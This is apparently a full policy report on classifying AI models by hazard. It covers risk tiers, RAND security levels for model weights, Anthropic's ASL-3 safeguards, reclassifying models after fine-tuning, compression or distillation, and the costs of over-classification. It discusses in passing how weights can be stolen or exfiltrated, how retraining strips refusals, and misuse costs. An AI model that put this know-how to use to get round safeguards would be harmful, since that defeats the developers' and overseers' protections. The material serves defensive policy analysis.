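Some experts think a scheme should measure risk. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, recommend sorting AI systems by expected harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. A regulator might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance, and would decide in advance which safeguards each tier required. People could then see how much risk they were being asked to accept, and from which companies, which a test score alone doesn't show.

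The memo recommends numbers where the evidence is good enough, tiers defined by representative scenarios where the uncertainty is too large for numbers, and tiers defined by capability only where scenarios don't work either. Cybersecurity is its best candidate for numbers, because companies already report incidents and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably appear before major ones.

The work of Anterola and colleagues suggests that the order in this advice should be different for hazard classes. Even in cybersecurity, their dollar estimate has a tenfold range when the other inputs are accepted as given. Their capability test has its own problems, but two laboratories can run it on the same model and compare the results. They say that their minimum threshold would still hold if the harm estimates changed.

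The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes a much simpler scheme in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). A system's tier depends mainly on how many of three traits it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | Trigger | Requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three traits | None |
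| RT1 | Strong in one | A safety audit by national authorities |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Official approval of evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can control it and switch it off |
| RT4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or over 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

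This scheme is easy to understand, and a rough assessment would cost very little. It makes some sense for loss of control, since a system that is capable, general and able to act alone would be harder to stop than one that lacks any of these traits. But it is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is in RT1 because it is very good at one narrow task. A program that designed dangerous viruses could be in RT1 for the same reason, and its developer would not have to register it before training.

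A company could make considerable progress in AI without reaching the compute limit in RT4, a weakness this limit shares with every fixed compute threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of 10²⁷ operations.

### Choosing a screen and a final criterion

A quick screen can tolerate more false alarms than a final classification can. Sending a harmless model for testing wastes a few thousand dollars, but clearing a dangerous one may leave it with no safeguards. The screen should therefore be cheap and cautious, and the final class should be accurate enough to justify the restrictions that come with it.

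Compute is the only one of these measurements that a developer can know exactly before training, so it is the natural first screen. The threshold should be 10²⁵ FLOP or lower, and regulators should revise it as algorithms improve. If a model falls below the threshold, they should conclude only that no test has been required yet.

After training, a general capability score is a better screen than perplexity because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning and testers can obtain it from the finished model. An unusually low perplexity is still a good reason to test a model, though a high one does not justify skipping the tests. Specialised biological tools need a separate screen based on their purpose and training data, since they may use little compute and do badly on general benchmarks.

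A model's final class should come from a test of the particular danger, at a fixed budget and with enough runs to give a reasonably narrow confidence interval. For hacking, something like the simulated network would do, with harder versions for higher classes. Expected harm is more useful for deciding where to put the boundaries between classes and how strictly to control a model once it has been classified.

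There is no adequate test yet for whether a model gives dangerous help with biology. Until there is, a scheme could grade the strength of the evidence, as the chemical system does for carcinogens, with separate classes for models known, presumed or suspected to give such help. Buyers could then distinguish a proven danger from one that nobody has managed to rule out.

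## What handling would each class require?

A developer that hosts a dangerous model has to stop thieves from taking the weights and stop customers from misusing the service. A laboratory can rely on one set of barriers because the public doesn't use its pathogens, but a hosted model may serve millions of strangers while its weights stay on a guarded server. A chatbot's filters are useless once a thief has the weights, and securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from asking for help with a weapon or copying the model's abilities through distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, six firms based in China have distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

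### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for securing model weights comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical controls it adds |
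|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, a log of who opens the files, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, encryption in transit, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
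| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which the top states can run over 100 times a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that keep the weights encrypted during use, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, extremely reliable suppliers, eight layers |

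The levels describe attackers, not models, so a developer or regulator still has to decide which models need which level. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts also insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, but others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

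RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 largely because developers have to keep their services online for customers. It thought that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

A cap on total outgoing data that was tight enough to stop someone from slowly stealing the weights would also disrupt normal service. Suppose 1,000 people are using a chatbot at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. The service is then sending out 200 kilobytes a second, enough to carry a 140-gigabyte file in about eight days. Developers would need specialised hardware that lets answers out but keeps the weights in. RAND recommended developing such devices, and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to put all the SL5 measures in place.

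### Work on SL5 since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has started to turn the top level into a specification. It published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), in March 2026. The task force is planning for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

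In their design, the weights stay in a "weight enclave", a small network segment with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they must work in pairs.

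This network is for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Customers can't connect to it, so the draft avoids the main problem of 2024. Thiergart and colleagues argue that this design suits a company close to automating AI research, because the value of the most advanced models will increasingly come from internal use. That may be right, but a company that wanted to sell access to the same model would have to keep a copy somewhere less secure.

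Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an adversary has tampered with. Current AI chips also have inadequate security features, and their makers generally don't design them to resist physical attack.

Official standards are at an early stage too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a first public draft from NIST, the American standards agency. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. The agenda of a NIST workshop (2026) also lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. The RAND standard may help developers more in the short term, since they are roughly at SL3.

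In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. They don't seem to have got much further since. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

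Given the incentives, slow progress is unsurprising. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its systems, so it will invest less in security than would be best for society. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, conclude that the government should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility. Some states have begun to legislate. An Illinois law will require large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027, according to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

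### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a working example of both kinds of protection, with a security standard for the file and a deployment standard for the service. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy describes them most fully. In the 2026 version, which replaced it, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong.

Under the deployment standard, Anthropic has to show that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the public service. It uses several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses, and hires testers to attack these defences. It also has to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. According to a footnote, a model with public weights may be unable to pass these tests, because further training would probably remove the safeguards. ASL-3 therefore rules out open weights in practice.

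The security standard is meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because Anthropic thinks a model at this level wouldn't add much to what these attackers can already do. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its staff in security or related work.

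In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. The policy defines them as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which includes an ordinary engineer with the right permissions. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop disgruntled employees. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and fall short of SL3, although people often treat the two as equivalent because they share a number.

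Anthropic's nonbinding 2026 recommendations for the whole industry go further. They call for security roughly in line with SL4 at the thresholds for new chemical or biological weapons and for automated AI research. At the research threshold, controls should apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic said in November that it had reached the research threshold, so by its own recommendations its weights now need security near SL4. If the *Financial Times*' sources are right, its security is at least a full level short of that.

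### Vetted users and tiers of openness

A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks some legitimate questions from vaccine researchers. Vetted access is meant to help these researchers: the developer checks who they are and what they need, then gives them a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's 2025 policy allows this only if other controls, such as monitoring, stored logs and an incident plan, give equivalent assurance. The researcher never receives the model weights, and Anthropic can close the account the same day if something goes wrong.

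Özcan and colleagues extend the idea to the weights. They want a model's openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and describe several ways to release it:

- **Open download** for most models, after a credible risk assessment.
- **Verified download** for advanced models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Only credentialed researchers could get the weights, much as they apply for medical data from UK Biobank.
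- **A sandbox**, in which researchers can run and study a model without receiving the raw weights.

They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these.

Verified download is the riskiest of these for a dangerous model, because the weights can leak from any approved researcher. RAND's 2024 report counts one earlier leak of a leading model, and arguably two, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had offered its model, LLaMA, only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating publicly within about a week. UK Biobank can accept some risk of this kind because a leak of medical records, though serious, doesn't give anyone a new ability. For a model in a high class, the sandbox is usually the better choice. Its main drawback is that some research, such as retraining the model in unusual ways, may need more freedom than the host allows.

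### A specimen handling table

The table below is an illustration that nobody has adopted. It covers only help with chemical and biological weapons. Class 1 models give little such help, Class 2 models significantly help people who have basic technical training, and Class 3 models can replace scarce experts. Each entry comes from an existing policy or recommendation.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
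|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | RAND SL1: access controls and a log, but no need to guard copies after publication | RAND SL3: central storage on dedicated machines | RAND SL4: isolated storage with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| Staff access | RAND SL1: only the access each person needs | RAND SL3: approval by several people, and software that hinders copying | Thiergart and colleagues: two people for every critical operation, and vetting by interview |
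| Transfer | Özcan and colleagues: open download after a risk assessment | Özcan and colleagues: download only by verified researchers who meet security standards | Thiergart and colleagues: encrypted drives for anything above the data limit |
| User access | Anthropic's ASL-2: a usage policy and refusal training | Anthropic's ASL-3: layered safeguards, with fewer restrictions for vetted users | Anthropic's 2026 recommendations: safeguards that even well-funded teams can't reliably get round |
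| Incident reporting | Anthropic's ASL-2: a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | Anthropic's ASL-3: prompt fixes, stored logs and the ability to alert the police | RAND SL4: reports of any suspected illegitimate incident |

Experts could reasonably dispute several entries. For the abilities in Class 2, Anthropic's 2026 recommendations mention precautions against opportunistic theft, which are closer to SL2 than SL3. Allowing verified download, in the same column, conflicts with ASL-3 because a recipient could remove the safeguards. A regulator would have to choose between the two, and the leaks are a good reason to choose ASL-3. The Class 3 rules on staff and transfer may be too strict, because they come from a draft written to defend against stronger attackers than SL4 covers.

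Incident reporting is the weakest row. None of its entries clearly requires a developer to warn governments and other companies that somebody has stolen its weights. This seems a serious omission for Class 3, because a cloud company can't look for a stolen model it hasn't heard about.

A model may have a different class for each danger. Storage, staff access and transfer should then follow the highest class, while user access can follow the class for each danger separately. For example, a service might block detailed questions about growing viruses and still answer nearly everything about software security.

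### Why weights are harder to contain than pathogens

The comparison with a laboratory works fairly well while the weights stay on the developer's own machines, but much less well once a copy gets out. Locked rooms, limited staff and checks at the exit protect a server in much the same way as they protect a laboratory freezer.

A 140-gigabyte file takes about 19 minutes to copy over a gigabit-per-second connection. The compressed 35-gigabyte version takes less than five, and copying doesn't degrade either one. Pathogens multiply too, but a thief has to keep them alive and know how to grow them. Doctors may also be able to stop an outbreak with vaccines or quarantine, while files have no equivalent of a vaccine. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button", and the same is true of stolen weights once the thief posts them.

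Downloaded weights also come without the developer's filters, account checks and logs, which all run on its servers. A solvent, by contrast, is shipped in a drum that contains it. The file can carry a hazard class label and a licence, but the recipient can ignore both. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

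*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that tries to build in protection that travels with the file. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it is too early to say how well the scheme works. If it works, it could make verified download much safer. It wouldn't help with open weights, which are meant to run on anyone's computer.

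Defenders of open release can reply that a file is harmless until someone runs it and acts on the answers. Websites can stop hosting a dangerous model. Cloud companies can check who rents large numbers of chips. Firms that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and software makers can fix the flaws that a model finds.

Like export controls on chips, these checks on cloud customers work better against large operations than small ones. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. Someone planning a single biological attack could therefore generate ten million tokens, far more than they could read, for at most $50, and no cloud company would notice. Running 10,000 copies around the clock at 50 tokens a second each would produce about 43 billion tokens and cost up to $216,000 a day, which is much easier to spot. Controls on computing power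 could therefore hinder mass automated hacking, or a rival's attempt to automate its research, but would do almost nothing to stop one careful person.

Controls on hosting are even weaker. Removing a model from a website makes it harder to find, but anyone who has already downloaded it still has a working copy and can post it elsewhere.

The reply is strongest for biology, because an attacker eventually needs physical materials. Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the plan came from a stolen model, an open one or a textbook. A hacker doesn't need such materials, and faster software repairs protect only the people who install them. These defences are worth having for any class of model because they lower the risk, but they don't restore the developer's control over the file.

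A model's class should have its greatest effect just before publication, while the developer can still withhold the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes staged release among its recommended controls. Staged release suits a model whose class is uncertain, because the developer can host the model for some months, watch what people manage to do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. If the developer finds a serious danger during that time, it can switch the service off.

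## When must a model be classified again?

A model's class can go out of date, unlike a chemical's, which stays the same because the substance doesn't change. This can happen when somebody changes the weights, or when attackers' tools, software defences and rival models change even though the weights haven't.

### Can a derived model keep its parent's class?

The classes proposed earlier depend on P(W, d, b), the best result that competent testers can get from weights W in domain d with budget b. If testers may spend part of the budget on further training, the result already covers cheap changes to the model. Suppose someone spends c dollars turning the weights W into W′. Whatever a tester can then do with W′ for b dollars, a tester could have done with W for b + c dollars, by making the same change first. So:

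P(W′, d, b) ≤ P(W, d, b + c)

If a model's class comes from a $100,000 test, a $500 retraining should rarely push the model above that class, so the derived model can keep its parent's class. After a $1 million retraining, the old test is very weak evidence of the new model's class. This reasoning assumes that the testers searched well and had the same data and ideas as the person who changed the model. The assumption would fail if that person had private laboratory data or used a trick that hobbyists discovered after the test.

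**Compression**, which means storing weights less precisely or deleting some of them, is the easiest case. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) expect that it will most likely make a model worse. The parent's class is then a safe upper limit, unless the copy is so much less expensive to run that an attacker is more likely to succeed on the same budget. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 1% of attempts, at $10 each, and its compressed copy succeeds in 0.8%, at $2.50 each. For $100, an attacker can make ten attempts with the original, with about a 10% chance of at least one success, or 40 attempts with the copy, with about a 27% chance. Testers should therefore try compression when they classify the parent. Saving the same weights in another file format doesn't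 affect the hazard, so the class should apply to the model and not to one exact sequence of bytes.

**Further training** is much harder to judge. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index that Kaplan used, largely because of reinforcement learning. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points on its own version of the index. A small amount of targeted training can matter too. Retraining Evo 2 on 110 human-infecting viruses restored some of the ability that its developers had tried to leave out, although the result was modest.

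Further training can also weaken a model's refusals. This shouldn't change the hazard class if the testers removed the refusals before classifying the parent, but anyone who runs the retrained model has to check the safeguards again.

Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that would let a developer calculate in advance how far a given amount of training might change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon. They also think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, so they propose measuring how much its behaviour has changed.

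They prefer to score both models in several broad areas of ability and add up the differences. A derived model that gains one point in each of four areas then has the same total change, 4, as one that gains four points in a single area. This may be reasonable for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, the question they were asked. For a hazard class, a gain of four points in one dangerous area is more worrying than one point in each of four, so the scheme should use the largest rise in any dangerous area.

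Their other method compares the models' answers question by question, and it suits hazard classes better because testers can limit it to one subject. It corrects for agreement by chance:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a parent and a derived model each get 80% of a set of four-choice biology questions right. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 95%, their agreement score, corrected for chance, is about 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. A low score would be a good reason to test the derived model properly, but a high score doesn't justify skipping the test, because a model can match its parent on easy questions and do much better on hard ones.

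A developer that trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge may ask for a lower class. The model should be given one only if testers can't restore the knowledge within the elicitation budget.

**Add-ons** do nothing alone, so the scheme should classify each one together with the model it was made for. Users can also combine add-ons, and twenty add-ons for one model allow more than a million combinations, too many to test. The practical course is to test add-ons one at a time with the model and give any combination at least the highest class among its parts.

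**Merging** two models takes almost no computing. No formula can classify the result the way one classifies chemical mixtures, because that formula depends on toxicologists being able to measure a dose. Averaging the weights of a good planner and a good virologist may not average their abilities, and the merged model could be better at planning work on viruses than either parent. A merged model should start with the higher of its parents' classes in each domain, and developers should test it if either parent is near the next class.

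### Two rules based on training compute

In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model may take on a provider's legal duties, depending mainly on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Above that threshold, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model, but its duties cover only the modification.

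If a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU line for further training is 10²⁵ operations. A company that trains it further with 10²⁴ operations spends about $1.4 million at the prices assumed earlier, but reaches only a tenth of the line. A $500 retraining uses about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/28,000 of the line. On the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, $500 would pay for training on about 860 million tokens, as much text as several thousand books. Training on that much text about one dangerous subject could well change the model's class for that subject.

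The line also depends on what the modifier knows. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. If a smaller model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a company that knows this can add 10²⁴ operations and stay well below its line of 3 × 10²⁴. The same retraining would make a company that doesn't know the figure a provider, because its line would be about 3.3 × 10²². The fallback gives modifiers a reason to find out the original compute, much as stand-in values encourage people to study poorly known chemicals.

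The EU's rule for when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider would be a poor trigger for reclassification. The threshold is high. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which is sensible if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork. The rule also applies only to downstream companies, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider keeps its legal duties, but a scheme that reclassified only "new" models could miss an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3.

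ECCN 4E091, the abandoned export-control entry, set an even higher threshold for models derived from published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled these only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the same rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) The extra training in the example is only 4% of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The model's total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations would also have been well below the entry's general threshold of 10²⁶. A developer could have spent nearly $35 million retraining a published model before this exclusion no longer applied.

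The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) kept closed, foreign-made weights under control after fine-tuning or compression. The rule's control-list entry counted all training compute, so further work could only increase a model's total. A listed model would therefore have stayed listed even if its developer had removed every dangerous ability.

Both rules measure how much work somebody did, which is easy to check but only loosely related to what capabilities the model gained. A better rule would also depend on what the training was for. Any training on dangerous biology or hacking should lead to a test in that domain, however little compute it used.

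### Distillation leaves no file to follow

A derived model usually contains some of its parent's weights, so an investigator may be able to trace it back to the parent. In distillation, a new model, the *student*, learns from the answers of another, the *teacher*, without copying its weights, so a label attached to those weights never reaches the student.

The EU threshold doesn't help with distillation, because it compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the model being modified, and the teacher may be a different model. ECCN 4E091 did cover distillation. If more than 10% of a student's training operations used unpublished data from a single teacher, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the teacher's own training compute.

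Suppose a student model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and its closed teacher model used 2 × 10²⁶. If 12% of the student's training was on the teacher's unpublished answers, its total would be at least 2.2 × 10²⁶, and the entry would cover it. At 9%, its total would stay at 2 × 10²⁵, and the entry would not cover it. The rule also counted only unpublished data, so a developer could apparently have avoided it by training on answers posted online. A company that secretly copies a rival's model doesn't know the rival's training compute and is unlikely to report the copying.

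Giving a distilled model the same class as its teacher would often be wrong. A student trained on a million answers about algebra has probably learned little about viruses from them, while one trained on laboratory advice may have learned a lot. The only dependable approach is to test the student as if it were an unrelated model. Where developers admit to distillation, regulators can use the teacher's class to decide which tests to run first.

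### When ordinary computers overtook the export limits

Export officials faced a similar problem with computers in the 1990s. They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, by the GAO (Congress's audit office), explains that MTOPS measured raw speed, not how well a machine would do a particular job. The table's figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

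| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and some others |
| February 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others | The same group |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same group |
| 2001 | 85,000 | The same group |
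| 2002 | 190,000 | The same group |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. It had to rise because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the faster ones would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China. Even the slowest of these desktops was at least 30 times as fast as the 1992 limit allowed.

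The machines remained as useful to a weapons designer as before. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, and a desktop of the same speed could have done the same calculations. In this report's terms, the hazard stayed the same, but the export restriction stopped working.

The process for raising the limit was also slow. A 1997 law required the president to justify any increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government, and then to wait six months before it took effect. Increases that President Clinton announced in July 1999 took effect on 1 February 2000, the same day his administration announced the next ones. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

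Officials could also raise a limit too easily. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO found that the Clinton administration had based its changes on which computers were available, instead of on the consequences for national security. Neither law nor regulation defined "widely available". When President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis.

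Eventually the measure itself went out of date, because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster and MTOPS measured clusters poorly. By 2006, officials had switched to weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Reinforcement learning is now making training compute a less reliable measure in a similar way, so those who run an AI scheme should expect to replace its criteria as well as its cut-offs.

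### How soon open-weight models catch up

For AI models, the nearest equivalent of the cheap desktop is an open-weight model that matches the best closed model of a few months earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar figure, about 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It adds that the gap "resets every release cycle", as closed developers release better models.

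Individual models vary more. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that some developers prepare their models for tests they can see. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

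These figures show roughly how long restricting a closed model can delay the spread of its abilities. Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated network attack in six of ten runs, came out in April 2026. If the gap in hacking holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due around October or November. Strict storage rules for Mythos Preview would still have been worthwhile, because defenders could have used those months to fix their software. After that, guarding its weights would do much less to keep the ability from criminals.

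### Why a class may need to fall

A model's hazard can fall if its targets become harder to attack. Suppose a model can break into most company networks this year, but software makers fix the flaws it relies on. If it then fails every time testers run it against next year's networks, its class for hacking should go down. A model's hazard rises when somebody finds a better way to use the same weights.

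The release of an equally capable open-weight model doesn't make a closed model any less hazardous, and a hospital choosing software still needs the warning. But it can make some handling requirements pointless, such as expensive protection against theft. If those requirements follow automatically from the class, a regulator can remove them only by lowering the class. It would be better to keep the class and relax the rules that no longer help. Filters on a public service might stay, since many people who would misuse a chatbot won't make the effort to run their own model.

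Under ECCN 4E091, a model's classification could be lowered but not raised again. The exemption for closed models depended on the compute needed to match the best published model. To give companies certainty, the rule said that this figure should not fall when algorithms improved. Suppose the figure was 3 × 10²⁶ operations and algorithms then became three times as efficient in each of the next two years. A model trained with 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations would then be as good as one that had earlier needed 2.6 × 10²⁷, but it would still be exempt, even if nobody had published anything nearly as capable.

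### What a reclassification rule needs

The rule first needs a list of events that trigger reclassification. Training in a dangerous domain should be one, as should any modification that costs more than, say, a tenth of the elicitation budget. A serious incident or a newly discovered way to elicit more capability from the model should lead to a new test of the parent model, and the result should apply to its descendants. A new use is a reason to reassess the AI system but not to reclassify the weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into a higher legal tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area, even if its designers never intended that use.

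Each class also needs an expiry date, because many changes won't set off any of the triggers. Six months seems reasonable for hacking classes, given how quickly open-weight models catch up. The 29 runs suggested earlier would cost about $14,500 per renewal, which a large developer could easily afford. Biological classes would need longer, since laboratory trials are too slow to repeat twice a year.

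A high class should stay in force after its expiry date until someone completes a new test, or a developer could escape it by doing nothing. An expired low class should change to "not tested", since an old finding that a model was harmless may no longer be true.

Old restrictions also waste inspectors' time. In January 2002, an American official testified that about 700 checks on exported computers were overdue. Some were for machines that were no longer fast enough to need control.

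A developer should be able to apply for a lower class with new evidence and receive an answer by a fixed deadline. An independent tester would establish what the model can do against current defences. A developer that wants relief from a handling rule because similar models are available should have to name an open-weight model that performs as well in the relevant domain. Citing an average gap of four months isn't enough, because the next open-weight model may be late or weak in that domain. The regulator should publish its reasons and say what harm it still expects, which would answer GAO's complaint about the computer limits.

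Somebody also has to be responsible for copies that no developer oversees. A start-up may go bankrupt, or a hobbyist may delete an account, while thousands of people keep the weights. Under the EU guideline, someone who retrains a model using less than a third of its original training compute normally doesn't become its provider. The original developer may never learn that the retrained copy exists.

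Under the chemical system, each supplier is responsible for the label on what it supplies. A website that offers model weights for download could similarly be required to record each model's parents and show its current class. A public registry could hold these records and flag all known descendants of a model for review whenever it raised that model's class. A government laboratory could retest the most popular orphaned models, while the others would keep a high class or revert to "not tested" when their classes expired.

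The registry would miss private copies and undeclared distillation. But a hospital that downloaded a model a year ago could look up the model's current class, whereas a label stored inside the file would still show the old one.

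## Would models be classified too high?

Anyone who assigns hazard classes has a reason to choose the higher one when in doubt. An official who puts a dangerous model in a low class will probably face an inquiry if somebody uses it in an attack. Putting a harmless model in a high class deprives some researchers of a useful tool, but few of them will ever know what they missed. Developers have a similar incentive to be cautious, because a catastrophe involving their model could ruin them, while wrongly refusing a question only annoys a customer.

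### When a false alarm is worth it

Suppose p is the probability that a model really has the hazard. If the regulator chooses the higher class and the model is harmless, the mistake costs Co. If it chooses the lower class and the model is dangerous, the mistake costs Cu. The expected cost of the higher class is (1 − p) × Co, and the expected cost of the lower class is p × Cu. The higher class is therefore the better choice when:

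p > Co / (Co + Cu)

If Cu is 99 times Co, the cut-off is 1%. A regulator with a hundred models, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous, should therefore put them all in the higher class, even though it will be wrong about roughly 98 of them. The loss from those mistakes is 98 × Co. Putting all hundred in the lower class would let about two dangerous models through, for a loss of 2 × 99 × Co, or 198 × Co.

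The rule works badly when the person applying it weighs errors differently from society. If a missed danger harms society 19 times as much as a needless restriction, the cut-off should be a 5% chance of danger. An official who fears a scandal may act as if the ratio were 99, which lowers the cut-off to 1%. The official will then restrict models with a 2% or 3% chance of being dangerous, even though society would be better off leaving them unrestricted.

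It is also easy to set Co too low, which gives nearly every model a high class. Users then stop taking the label seriously and become careless with the dangerous models too. Over-classification can also prevent research, and people can die as a result if the model would have helped someone develop a vaccine or repair hospital software. It also protects the biggest developers from competition, because a large company can spread the cost of secure storage over millions of customers, while a university laboratory may give up on releasing its model.

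When regulators are unsure how to classify a model, the best response is often a better test. A perfect test of all hundred models would prevent 98 needless restrictions, so it would be worth paying up to 0.98 × Co per model. For a popular model, that is probably far more than $14,500, the cost of 29 runs of the simulated network attack. Biology has no such test yet, so regulators will have to rely on the formula for longer there.

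### Government secrets

Government secrecy is a likely place to find over-classification because officials rarely get into trouble for keeping too much secret. Auditors at the US National Archives examined a sample of records that agencies had withdrawn from public access. They judged 24% of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports in *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*.

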